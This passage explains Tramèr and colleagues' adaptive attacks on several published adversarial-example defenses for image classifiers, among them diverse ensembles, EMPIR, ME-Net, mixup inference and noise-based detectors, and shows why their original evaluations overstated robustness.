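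Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. It passes the networks' raw outputs through a sigmoid, another name for an S-shaped function, then takes a logarithm, then applies softmax. The cross-entropy loss then takes another logarithm. Here is how the most common sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, behaves as the raw output grows:

| Raw output | After the sigmoid | Slope |
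|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

In 32-bit arithmetic the last output rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes the slope from the rounded output gets exactly zero. Tanh flattens twice as fast. The slope of a logarithm instead grows without limit as its input approaches zero. The attacker's gradient is a product of all these slopes, so it can vanish or become extremely large. These problems need not affect the classifier's answers. In exact arithmetic, applying softmax to the logarithms of a set of probabilities returns the same probabilities, which may be why the fault was easy to overlook.

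The adaptive attack removed the sigmoids and the logarithm from the function it targeted and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, whose gradient doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. This reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation bound of 0.031.

Repairing the gradient caused most of the drop in accuracy, from the 57% in the original paper to under 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then brought it below 5% with three ordinary techniques. They targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each of those attacks from five random starting points, and kept an adversarial example from any of the 100 steps rather than only the last. This took up to 4,500 steps per image. They don't report how much each technique contributed.

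Tramèr and colleagues measured only accuracy. Verma and Swami had also claimed that their model often gives adversarial examples a low probability, which could be useful in a system that rejects doubtful inputs. The break doesn't show whether that claim is true, though Verma and Swami's evidence for it came from the same faulty attack. Tramèr and colleagues leave as an exercise the related question of whether the defense would do better if it answered only when every bit matched a codeword.

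Researchers have kept working on the idea. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports accuracy up to 17.4 percentage points higher than Verma and Swami's on CIFAR-10 under attack, but a lead over a defense that fails this badly is weak evidence. More relevantly, Philippon and Gagné (2023) report in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that ensembles built on codewords do better than ordinary ones under adaptive attacks, though they accept that most ensemble defenses remain vulnerable to such attacks. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) develops learned codewords further as a defense.

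### Rewarding disagreement about the wrong classes

Verma and Swami made their networks differ by giving them different tasks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Pang, Xu and colleagues gave every network the same task and changed the training loss instead. Their ensemble averages the class probabilities of three networks. The loss encourages the networks to disagree only about the nine wrong classes, because accuracy on clean images would suffer if they disagreed about the right one.

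The loss for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is

$$L(x,y) = \sum_{k} L_{\text{CE}}\big(F^k(x), y\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(F(x)\big) - \beta \log \mathrm{Vol}^2\big(\{\tilde{F}^k_{\setminus y}(x)\}\big)$$

where $F^k$ stands for the probabilities from network $k$ and $F$ for their average. (Tramèr and colleagues print the volume term without its logarithm.) The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, summed over the networks.

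The volume term measures disagreement. For each network, drop the correct class and rescale the other nine probabilities so that they form an arrow of length 1 in nine-dimensional space. If two of the three arrows point the same way, they span no volume. If all three are at right angles, they span the largest possible volume, which is 1. For a picture of a dog, one ideal arrangement would be:

| | Dog | 0.1 each | 0 each |
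|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | plane, car, bird | the other six |
| Network 2 | 0.7 | cat, deer, frog | the other six |
| Network 3 | 0.7 | horse, ship, truck | the other six |

A change that pushes network 1 towards "bird" should then have less effect on the other two. The designers found that adversarial examples made on one network worked less often on the others.

The entropy term $\mathcal{H}$ is largest when the averaged probabilities are spread evenly, so it keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Without it, the networks could minimize the rest of the loss by putting all their probability on the correct class, which Pang and colleagues prove would be the best solution. The volume term would then have no useful effect, because volume depends only on the directions of the arrows.

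On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble had an error rate of 6.56%, slightly lower than the 6.78% of an ordinary ensemble. Under PGD with a bound of 0.01, about a third of the usual bound, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this loss that would interfere with gradients, and the designers' theory supports them. With the settings in question, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the theory predicts that a perfectly trained ensemble would be only about 59% confident in the correct class, so cross-entropy gradients shouldn't vanish as they did in the MMC defense. That suggested that an ordinary attack would work if run properly.

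### Seven attacks, and ten steps

Pang and colleagues' tests were less thorough than they look, because three of the seven attacks they used are similar and tend to fail on the same models. These three are PGD, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and BIM with momentum. BIM differs from PGD only in starting at the original image rather than at a random point nearby.

Two of the original results looked odd to Tramèr and colleagues. One was that, at a bound of 0.02, the ensemble seemed to beat adversarial training, by 30.4% to 27.8%. They made a mistake here, because 30.4% is the ensemble's accuracy under PGD and 27.8% is the adversarially trained model's accuracy under BIM. A like-for-like comparison gives a mixed picture:

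| Attack at 0.02 | Diverse ensemble | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 31.0% | 27.8% |
| PGD | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| BIM with momentum | 35.9% | 32.7% |

So the suspicion still has some basis, but not in the pair of numbers they quoted.

Oddly, BIM also tended to do better than PGD, although PGD's random start usually helps if it has any effect. BIM did better in most of the paper's CIFAR results but in none of its MNIST results. The limited number and size of the steps may explain BIM's advantage. These attacks took ten steps of one tenth of the bound, so at a bound of 0.01 a pixel could move by at most 0.01 in total. A pixel that started at its original value, as in BIM, could just reach the edge of the permitted range if every step went in the same direction. A pixel that PGD's random start put 0.005 below its original value would need to move 0.015 to reach the upper edge,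 which was more than ten steps allowed.

The obvious remedy was to let the attack travel further. Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' own code and trained weights and changed the settings a little at a time, at a bound of 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original paper | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
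| Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Increasing the number of PGD steps caused nearly half of the drop in the defense's accuracy. Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference, which indicated that PGD had converged. The original evaluation used default attack settings, which other researchers had tuned on other defenses. Carlini and colleagues warned against this practice in guidelines that came out a month after the defense first appeared online.

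### Coming at the image from the other side

PGD had stopped making progress on the last few images, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that searches differently, usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced it by adding gradients to the idea behind the earlier Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final labels.

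PGD works outwards from near the clean image. The Brendel-Bethge attack, like the Boundary Attack, works inwards from an image that the model already gets wrong. It finds the boundary, where the model is undecided between the correct class and a wrong one, by searching along the line between the two images, and then follows it. At each step it looks for the move $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \|x - \tilde{x} - \delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad 0 \le \tilde{x} + \delta \le 1, \quad b \cdot \delta = c, \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r$$

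where $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ the current one. In words, it gets as close to the clean image as it can while keeping pixel values valid, staying on the boundary and not moving too far at once. The gradient supplies $b$, the direction in which the boundary faces, and $c$ corrects for any drift away from it. The limit $r$ keeps each move short enough for a flat approximation of the boundary to hold.

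Brendel and colleagues' attack uses gradients only near the decision boundary, where they are most likely to be reliable. Close to the clean image, a confident model may give PGD very little useful gradient. In their comparison of untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on six models, their attack reduced accuracy more than PGD on all six, but the gap ranged from 14 percentage points on an undefended ImageNet network to 0.1 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The attack is therefore most useful as an additional check when PGD may have got stuck.

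Tramèr and colleagues started the attack on the diverse ensemble from images that PGD had made with a much larger bound of 0.15. Twenty steps reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times on the images still classified correctly reduced it to 0%. Pang and colleagues could not have run this attack before they first released their paper, because it didn't exist yet. They could have made the changes that reduced accuracy from 48% to 7%, since those needed only PGD.

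The 0% accuracy is for the ensemble without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training and reported 36.2% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation size of 0.02, compared with 32.8% for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on the combination, but Pang and colleagues measured the gain with the same PGD attack of ten short steps, so there is little reason to trust it.

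### A vote between precise and imprecise networks

In *EMPIR* (2020), Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran made their networks differ by storing numbers at different levels of precision. A network normally keeps its weights and activations as 32-bit numbers. Two bits allow only four values, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so activations of 0.40 and 0.45 both become 1/3 and a small change can disappear. Earlier work had found that low-precision networks resisted attacks better but made more mistakes on clean images. Sen and colleagues hoped to get both robustness and accuracy by having one full-precision and two low-precision networks take a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, both low-precision networks had 2-bit activations, while one had 4-bit weights and the other 2-bit weights. The ensemble needed less than 25% more computation and memory than the full-precision network alone.

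The EMPIR paper's main result was that EMPIR raised average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 11.6% to 26.8%. That average covers four attacks, but an attacker can choose the most effective one. Under PGD, the most effective of the four against EMPIR, accuracy was 13.55%, only about three points above the undefended network's 10.69%. Even the undefended network's figure looks too high, because the perturbation bound was 0.1, more than three times the usual one, and a good attack of that size should leave an ordinary network with almost no accuracy.

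The same results contained other warning signs. A one-step attack reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 20.45%, while the 40-step BIM reduced it only to 24.59%. A one-step attack doing more damage than an iterative one is a standard symptom of gradient masking. Sen and colleagues also reported that EMPIR did better than PGD adversarial training, but the adversarially trained model was a poor baseline. They had trained it with perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy under PGD was 8.52%, lower than the undefended network's.

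Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so Tramèr and colleagues first checked whether it had left the original attack without useful gradients. It had not, because the code already used a smooth substitute for the rounding, in the style of BPDA. They then ran PGD on all three networks together with the simplest loss they could think of, the cross-entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. Sen and colleagues had instead averaged the gradients of only the networks that voted for the winning class.

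The new loss has an obvious defect, which Tramèr and colleagues knew about. The defense takes a vote, and a vote can disagree with an average. Suppose that a picture shows a cat, the only other class is dog, and an attacker is comparing two altered versions of it. The table gives the probability of "cat" from each network:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Attack loss | Majority vote |
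|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Cat |
| Version B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.46 | Dog |

An attacker maximizing the loss would choose version A, but the ensemble still classifies it correctly. Version B fools the ensemble even though its loss is less than half as large. The same kind of inconsistent loss had misled the designers of other defenses.

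Tramèr and colleagues tried this attack anyway before spending time on a better one. After 100 steps of PGD at a bound of 0.031, accuracy was 1.5%. Any image within 0.031 of the original is also within 0.1, so accuracy at a bound of 0.1 can't be above 1.5%. Sen and colleagues had reported 13.5% at that bound.

The example suggests why the defect did so little harm. With two classes, the average and the vote can disagree only while the average probability of the correct class is between one third and two thirds. Below one third, at least two of the three networks must have misclassified the image. With ten classes, the average may have to fall further, but a successful attack keeps pushing it down. The same change to the image could also lower the correct class's probability in all three networks, and low precision did not prevent that. The parts of this loss therefore don't have to conflict,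 as they can with a detector.

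## Why did compressing, masking or mixing the input not remove the perturbation?

Three of the thirteen defenses use a single network and process each image before classifying it. If an adversarial perturbation is a delicate pattern, compressing the image, deleting some of its pixels or blending it with other images might destroy the pattern while leaving the object recognisable.

A defense that applies a processing step $p$ before a classifier $f$ computes $f(p(x))$. A white-box attacker can target this whole function, just as with an ensemble. Testing the defense only with perturbations crafted on $f$ alone can make it look strong, because those perturbations often fail on the full system.

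### Keeping the strongest frequencies

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposes a defense against attacks under the $\ell_0$ bound, which limits how many pixels an attacker may change but not by how much. Stickers on a road sign are a real-world example.

The defense uses the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength. In natural images, a few coefficients carry most of the content, which is also why JPEG compression works. The defense keeps the $k$ largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and transforms the result back into an image. For MNIST, $k$ is 40 out of 784. The network trains on images compressed this way, which lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

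Compression alone would not be enough, because a single extreme pixel affects all the coefficients. Suppose that four pixels all have a brightness of 5, that an attacker sets one of them to 25, and that the defense keeps only the coefficient for the average. The compressed image then has a brightness of 10 everywhere. Bafna and colleagues therefore estimate the picture and the damage together, using a method called iterative hard thresholding:

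$$\hat{x}^{[i+1]} = \big(F(y - e^{[i]})\big)_{h(k)}, \qquad e^{[i+1]} = \big(y - F^{-1}\hat{x}^{[i]}\big)_{h(t)}$$

Here $y$ is the attacked image, $F$ is the transform, $\hat{x}$ is the current estimate of the coefficients and $e$ is the current estimate of the attacker's changes. The subscript $h(k)$ means keeping the $k$ largest entries, and $t$ is the number of pixels the attacker may change. In the four-pixel example, the estimated brightness goes from 10 to 3.75, then 6.25, 4.69 and 5.31, approaching the true value of 5.

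They also prove that the recovered coefficients end up close to the original ones if the attacker changes few enough pixels, but at the image size in their MNIST experiments, the proof doesn't cover even one changed pixel. It works only if a changed pixel looks very different from any image that $3k$ coefficients can produce. By the proof's constants, those coefficients must hold less than 4% of a single pixel's energy, but the best 120 of the 784 always hold at least 15%. The case for the defense therefore rests on its test results.

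### A claim about 55 pixels

For those tests, Bafna and colleagues made adversarial examples with existing attacks, applied the recovery method and measured the network's accuracy. Against JSMA, which picks out the pixels that most influence the answer, the method raised accuracy from 31.1% to 77.7% with 55 pixels changed. Against Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_0$ attack, it raised accuracy from 0% to 72.8%.

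None of these attacks took the recovery method into account. The designers considered an attacker who would, but thought it unclear how such an attack could work because they believed their defense was non-differentiable. They also suggested starting the recovery from random values as further protection, but did not do this in their experiments.

Tramèr and colleagues thought the high accuracy at 55 pixels was improbable for any defense. Jacobsen and colleagues had shown in 2019 that changing 25 pixels can make people read an MNIST digit differently. By changing 55, an attacker could turn many 3s into 8s, and a classifier that still labeled them "3" would be wrong. Accuracy that high is a sign of a weak attack, as with the grey squares in the test of error-correcting codes.

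Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the recovery step in a library that computes gradients automatically and found that it was already differentiable, so the adaptive attack needed no smooth substitute for it. (Strictly speaking, keeping the $k$ largest entries is the same operation as k-WTA and has the same kind of jumps, but here the gradient between the jumps was good enough.) They then ran Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_0$ attack on the recovery step and the network together, without any other change. This attack runs gradient descent, here for up to 500 steps, freezes some pixels at their original values and repeats with the rest.

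The attack needed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended model, so the defense seems to have added nothing. The comparison is a bit loose, since the 15 comes from an earlier paper, not from the same network without its defense. The new attack was also untargeted, which Tramèr and colleagues say mirrors the original evaluation, but Bafna and colleagues had used random targets, which are harder to reach. And 14.8 can't be the median of a set of whole numbers, so it may be a mean. The original claim still fails. If the mean is 14.8 and the attack succeeded on every image, at most 27% of the images can have needed 55 pixels or more, so accuracy at 55 pixels can't be near 77.7%.

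The defense also has a separate version for adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that cause a classifier to label a picture as, for example, a toaster. The study did not test this version. On 700 ImageNet pictures with such a patch, it raised accuracy from 12.0% to 59.7%, but the patches were again designed without taking the defense into account.

### Blending the image with other images

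The sparse Fourier defense processes the same image in the same way every time. The other two defenses make random choices, so an attacker can't know exactly what the network will receive.

Mixup is a training method in which a network learns from blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions. This encourages the network's output to change smoothly from one image to the other. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, extended the blending to the moment of classification. Their defense blends the input $x$ with randomly drawn clean images $s_k$ and averages the network's outputs:

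$$F_{\text{MI}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k\big)$$

In the relevant version, $\lambda$ is 0.6, and the other images come from classes that the network did not predict for the input.

The designers expected blending to help in two ways. It shrinks the perturbation, so a change of 8 levels in a pixel becomes one of 4.8, and it moves the perturbation onto a very different picture from the one the attacker designed it for. The shrinking is less useful than it sounds, because the blend also contains only 60% of the original picture, which weakens the evidence for the correct class too. The defense helps only if blending weakens the perturbation's effect more than it weakens that evidence.

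Most of the original tests used an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know about the blending and attacks the network alone. The strongest base model used interpolated adversarial training, which combines adversarial training with mixup. These are its results on CIFAR-10, with 200 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255:

| Step added before classification | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under oblivious attack |
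|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Random noise | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% |
| Random cropping (better of two versions) | 83.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixup inference | 84.2% | 63.3% |

Mixup inference performs better, but random cropping achieves most of the same gain. The table mainly shows that perturbations crafted without any of these steps are easy to disturb. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping such tests in an appendix as a sanity check, since it isn't hard to defend against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

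### Where the averaging happens

Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which left the defense with about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because this was close to the oblivious result, and an attack that takes a defense into account should normally do much better than one that ignores it.

The original paper's main text describes this attack as averaging finished perturbations, each made with different blended images, but the appendix describes it as averaging the gradients over many blends at every step of a single attack. Tramèr and colleagues checked the source code and found that it averaged the finished perturbations.

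The difference is large for an attack such as PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose that raising a certain pixel value helps the attacker in 60% of the blends and lowering it helps in the other 40%, and that every finished perturbation pushes the value all the way to its limit of 8 levels. The average of the finished perturbations is then

$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times (-8) = 1.6$$

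so the attacker uses only a fifth of the permitted change. If the gradients are equally strong in all the blends, their average is positive at every step. PGD then takes full steps upwards and reaches 8. There is also no guarantee that an average of perturbations that each work on one blend will work on any blend at all, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that these attacks were not effective to begin with.

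Their own attack computed the gradient through the whole blending process, using as many blends as the defense and drawing new images to blend in at every step. They say they did not need EOT for this defense, but taking the gradient through an average over fresh random blends has much the same effect. After 50 steps of PGD, accuracy was 43.9%.

The undefended base model kept 42.5% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD and 43.5% under 50 steps. The attack therefore removed almost all of the apparent gain of 21 percentage points, while the blending still reduced accuracy on clean images by more than five points. Tramèr and colleagues think more steps or repetitions would probably lower the 43.9% further, but they did not try because each step runs the network on many blends. They attacked only this version of the defense, at its designers' suggestion.

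Randomness can also lead an attacker to overstate an attack's success. If a randomized defense misclassifies each clean image 5% of the time because of an unlucky draw, an attacker who submits each image 20 times and counts any error as a success will "fool" the defense on about 64% of the images without changing any pixels. A fair test measures how often a perturbation works over new random draws, so Tramèr and colleagues drew new images to blend in when they tested their perturbations.

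### Deleting pixels and filling them in again

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a defense that randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image from the remaining pixels. They expected the deletion to break up the perturbation and the reconstruction to restore the object.

The reconstruction relies on matrix estimation, the kind of method that a film service can use to predict the ratings a viewer hasn't given. It treats the image as a table of numbers and assumes that a few basic patterns, mixed in different proportions, can nearly reproduce every row. This is a reasonable assumption for small photographs. In 90% of CIFAR images, fewer than five such patterns hold at least 90% of the energy. The main version of ME-Net looks for the table $\hat{M}$ that solves

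$$\min_{\hat{M}} \|\hat{M}\|_* \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{M}_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \ \text{for every pixel that survived}$$

where $X$ is the masked image. The nuclear norm $\|\hat{M}\|_*$ adds up the strengths of all the patterns in the table, so it tends to be small when a few patterns are enough. A faster version, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), splits the masked image into patterns and throws away the weak ones.

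The network trains on ten reconstructions of each image, made with different masks. To classify a new image, the defense draws one random mask. The most robust version on CIFAR-10 kept each pixel with a probability of about one half.

Other researchers had already broken defenses similar to ME-Net, but Yang and colleagues had tested theirs more thoroughly than most. Their main white-box attack was 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, with BPDA using the identity function as a smooth substitute for the masking and reconstruction. ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy under this attack, while three earlier defenses that processed the input kept between 0% and 9%. ME-Net combined with adversarial training reached 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

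They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net:

| Attack, 1,000 steps | ME-Net alone | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Perturbation made for a reconstructed image | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| BPDA limited to the image's main patterns | 64.9% | 74.7% |

Both attacks in the last two rows did worse than the general-purpose attack in the first row, so their results are weak evidence of how well the defense would withstand a good adaptive attack. Yang and colleagues nevertheless took them as evidence of robustness.

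### One mask or forty

Tramèr and colleagues considered BPDA suitable here but saw that the original attack did not properly handle the random masks. Yang and colleagues had restarted it several times from different points, but restarts usually don't help much if every step still follows a gradient computed from a single mask.

A simplified calculation shows the problem. Assume that the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 over all masks, but varies between masks with a standard deviation of 5, following a normal distribution. PGD moves the value by 2 levels per step and stops at 8 levels in either direction:

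| Masks averaged at each step | Chance of stepping the right way | Average change after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 3.8 levels |
| 40 | 90% | 7.7 levels |

With one mask per step, the value keeps moving back and forth, so running the attack for longer doesn't reliably bring it to the limit, but averaging over more masks does.

Tramèr and colleagues worked mainly on the USVT version, for which the designers could give them trained models. They first repeated the original kind of attack with 200 steps, then added EOT with 40 random masks per step:

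| Attack on the USVT version | ME-Net alone | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with EOT | 15% | 32% |

The 32% accuracy is lower than the more than 40% that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the cause is probably that training used a weak attack, in this case PGD with BPDA and no averaging over masks.

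The same attack reduced a plain model with the nuclear-norm reconstruction to 13% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained version, which had a reported accuracy of 52.8%, because they had no trained copy and estimated that training one would take about ten years of processor time. The adversarially trained USVT model had scored almost the same in the original tests, at 51.9%, so there is good reason to expect a similar drop.

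The original paper reported even higher accuracy for ME-Net under black-box attacks, with 93.0% under a score-based attack and 87.4% under the decision-based Boundary Attack. Both attacks work badly against randomized defenses because they compare the model's outputs on slightly different images, and a difference in output may come from a new random mask instead of the change to the image.

### What the network had learned

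The attack reduced the USVT model's accuracy to 15%. To learn why it did not go lower, Tramèr and colleagues first checked whether masking and reconstruction returned something close to the original image, as BPDA with the identity function assumes. They found that USVT filled in almost nothing on CIFAR-10 images, so its output was nearly the same as the masked image. They then tried a more exact attack that used the true gradient of the masking and approximated only the reconstruction, but it did slightly worse. This is likely because random masking, averaged over many masks, only dims every pixel by the same proportion, so the identity function still gives a usable direction for the attack.

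Next they removed the masking and reconstruction and attacked the network alone. An ordinary network has close to 0% accuracy under such an attack, but they could not get this network's accuracy below 10% at 8/255. Its gradients also formed patterns that a person could interpret, which researchers had previously seen in adversarially trained networks. But this network had trained only on masked and reconstructed images, not on adversarial examples.

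In a related test, Yang and colleagues had attacked only the network and reported 77.4% accuracy after 40 steps. They probably put the masking back before measuring accuracy. If so, their test measured how easily a mask disturbs a perturbation made without it, and the 10% is a better measure of the network's own robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the result supports the designers' idea that training on masked and reconstructed images can lead a network to learn somewhat more robust features. Most of the protection that survived their attack seems to come from this training and not from the masking at test time, which was supposed to destroy the perturbation.

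The effect is small, however, since a classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would also keep 10% accuracy under any attack. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would reduce the network's accuracy below 10%. A more practical benefit may be higher accuracy on clean images, which their attacks don't affect. ME-Net raised it from 93.4% to 94.9% when it kept at least 80% of the pixels. The more robust version, which deleted about half of them, reduced it to 89.2%.

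## Why did three detectors of adversarial inputs fail?

A defense that can't remove a perturbation might still detect it and reject the input. Three of the thirteen defenses add such a detector to an ordinary network. (Others, built from one model per class, also reject some inputs.) Two of the three protect image classifiers, and the third protects a speech recognition system.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the first detector because it relies on what they call a common misconception, that the peculiarities of examples made by standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples.

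### Using noise as a probe

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) noted that image classifiers usually cope well with random noise. They conjectured that noise does disrupt adversarial perturbations, because an attack fits them so closely to one image. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", and the defense adds noise, the logits should shift back towards "cat". The shift is usually too small to restore the right answer, but a detector can measure it.

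Let $y$ be the class the network predicts and $i$ any other class. The gap between their logits is

$$\Delta_{y,i}(x) = z(x)_i - z(x)_y$$

which is negative because $y$ has the largest logit. The detector adds random noise $\delta$ to the image many times and computes the average change in the gap:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\Delta_{y,i}(x+\delta) - \Delta_{y,i}(x)\big]$$

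The defense rejects the image if this value exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. Each pair of classes has its own threshold. The designers also rescale the values using averages from clean images, but this doesn't matter for the attack. The class whose value exceeds its threshold by the most is a good guess at the true class, so the defense can try to correct an image as well as reject it.

On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD examples at a bound of 8/255 and rejected only 0.2% of clean images. Roth and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the defense and runs PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, a form of EOT. Against this attacker, the test caught 71.4% of adversarial examples and rejected 4.5% of clean images. They had also tried following the gradient through the test itself, but averaging worked better. They concluded from these results that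 even an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it.

### Two ways to fail the noise test

Tramèr and colleagues rearranged the test statistic to find out why these attacks failed. Two of its four logits come from the image without noise, so they don't vary with $\delta$ and can move outside the average:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

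The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead without noise, a measure of confidence. The term $s_1$ is the negative of that class's average lead with noise, so it rises when noise weakens the prediction. Their sum is how much the noise reduces the lead on average.

Here is an invented example with two classes and a threshold of 2:

| Input | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise | $s_1$ | Sum | Result |
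|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 | 5 | −5 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD example | 30 | 15 | −15 | 15 | Rejected |
| Smallest perturbation that works | 0.1 | −4 | 4 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| PGD averaged over noise | 35 | 29 | −29 | 6 | Rejected |

PGD keeps making the network more confident in the wrong class, which builds a large lead over the correct class that noise can then reduce. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stops just past the boundary between the two classes, so noise easily pushes the image back across. Averaging PGD over noise preserves more of the lead, but the loss still rewards abnormally high confidence, and losing even a small fraction of such a large lead can exceed the detector's threshold.

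A measurement by Roth and colleagues fits this explanation. Clean images were an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.27 from the nearest class boundary, and PGD examples were 0.37 away. Roth and colleagues used this to rule out the possibility that the test worked simply because adversarial examples lie closer to a boundary. The distances also show that PGD examples lay deeper inside their class than clean images did. An attacker therefore needs an adversarial example that the model classifies about as confidently as a clean image, and that is about as resistant to noise.

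### Copying a clean image's logits

A feature-matching attack is a direct way to make such an example. If $x^*$ is the clean image from another class that the attacker wants to match, the attack searches for

$$\min_{x'} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x^*)\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\phi$ stands for the values at the chosen layer. To a person, $x'$ still looks like the original image $x$. But everything after that layer depends only on $\phi$, so a perfect match gives $x'$ the same label as $x^*$, with the same confidence. The same match also gets past a detector that relies on those values, so the attacker doesn't have to balance two goals.

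The method may not produce a close match if the perturbation bound is too tight. Matching one layer also doesn't control the values at earlier layers, or how the matched values change when a defense adds noise.

For each class $t$, Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$, then used PGD to bring the attacked image's logits $z(x')$ close to those of $x_t$ by minimising $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$. If the clean image's top logit leads the next by 6, raising the attacked image's lead to 30 increases this loss, whereas it would lower cross-entropy. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples.

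They also tested a version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image. It caught even fewer examples, 10%. With more tests, a clean image has more chances to fail one, so the designers have to make each test more lenient to keep the false-positive rate fixed. (The study describes this as lowering the thresholds, but a detector that rejects values above a threshold becomes more lenient when the threshold goes up.)

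The attack had lowered $s_2$ to a normal level but had not directly targeted $s_1$. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added EOT to the logit-matching loss, so that the attack also accounted for noisy copies. The classifier was still wrong every time, and detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags clean images. The original evaluation had also averaged over noise, but with a loss that pushed confidence too high.

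Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work less well against a detector added to an adversarially trained classifier, because earlier work found it hard to make such a classifier's logits match those of another class. They leave open how well that combination would perform.

### The same weakness, found in 2019

Another group had already published a very similar attack. In July 2019, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, introduced what they called the logit mimicry attack. Instead of copying one clean image, they averaged the logits of many clean images from the target class, both without noise ($h_t$) and with noise ($h'_t$), and minimised

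$$\alpha\,\|z(x') - h_t\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|z(x'+\delta) - h'_t\|_2$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network trained to recognise adversarial examples from their logits with and without noise. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10 for one noise level, with 5% of clean images rejected:

| Attack | Original test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
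| Carlini-Wagner loss averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The middle row supports the argument that averaging over noise isn't enough when the attack uses the wrong loss. At the other three noise levels, the original test still detected 52% to 88% of the noise-averaged examples, but less than 1% of the mimicry examples.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to fix the trained detector by retraining it on mimicry examples. The new detector caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% when the attack also targeted the new detector. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, it caught only 2.9% of the examples from a fresh attack that also targeted it. They concluded that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples. Experiments with one network on one dataset can't establish a conclusion that general, but they are strong evidence against this kind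 of test.

Both attacks use the network's gradients and knowledge of the test. *Beware the Black-Box* later used the defense to study whether an attacker who doesn't know what kind of test it uses could get past it by sending it queries.

### Near a boundary, but steady under noise

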